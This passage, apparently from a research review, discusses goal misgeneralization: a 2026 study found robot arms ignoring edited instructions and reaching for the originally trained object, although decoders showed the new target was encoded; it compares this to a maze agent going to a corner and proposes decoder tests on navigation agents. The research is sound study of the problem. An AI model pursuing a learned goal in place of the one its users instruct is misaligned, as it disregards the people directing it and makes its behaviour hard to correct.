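*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between information and behaviour in robot arms that follow written instructions. The researchers left the scene unchanged and edited the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. Across four models in simulation, the arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Two of the models behaved similarly on real robots.

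In those two models, linear decoders could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activity at the instruction's words. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success on the original tasks, so the instruction also affected behaviour. The models therefore encoded the new words but still went to the old target. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a model can learn what to do from the scene alone. The same kind of training led Langosco and colleagues' mouse to go to the corner.

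It is less clear whether the models represented the new target's location. The decoders recovered its name, and a network can represent the name "BBQ sauce" without connecting it to a bottle on the table. In one example, attention from the word for the new target stayed on the old object. The training data included every object in the simulated scenes, which suggests that the models could have picked up the new target, but not necessarily from that position.

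No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have decoded a known goal from a recurrent, reward-trained navigation agent on trips where the agent ignored that goal. Mini and colleagues could track cheese that their agent sometimes ignored, but their network had no memory and saw the whole maze. Brown and Young recorded which of two objects their agents preferred, testing each agent in more than 250 environments, but they studied only behaviour. The agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closest to what such a test needs, because they have recurrent memory and choose among food patches they have visited before. The researchers already record the hidden states and paths, so they could start by training a decoder for the location of each remembered patch and testing it on the steps when the agent is heading for a different one.
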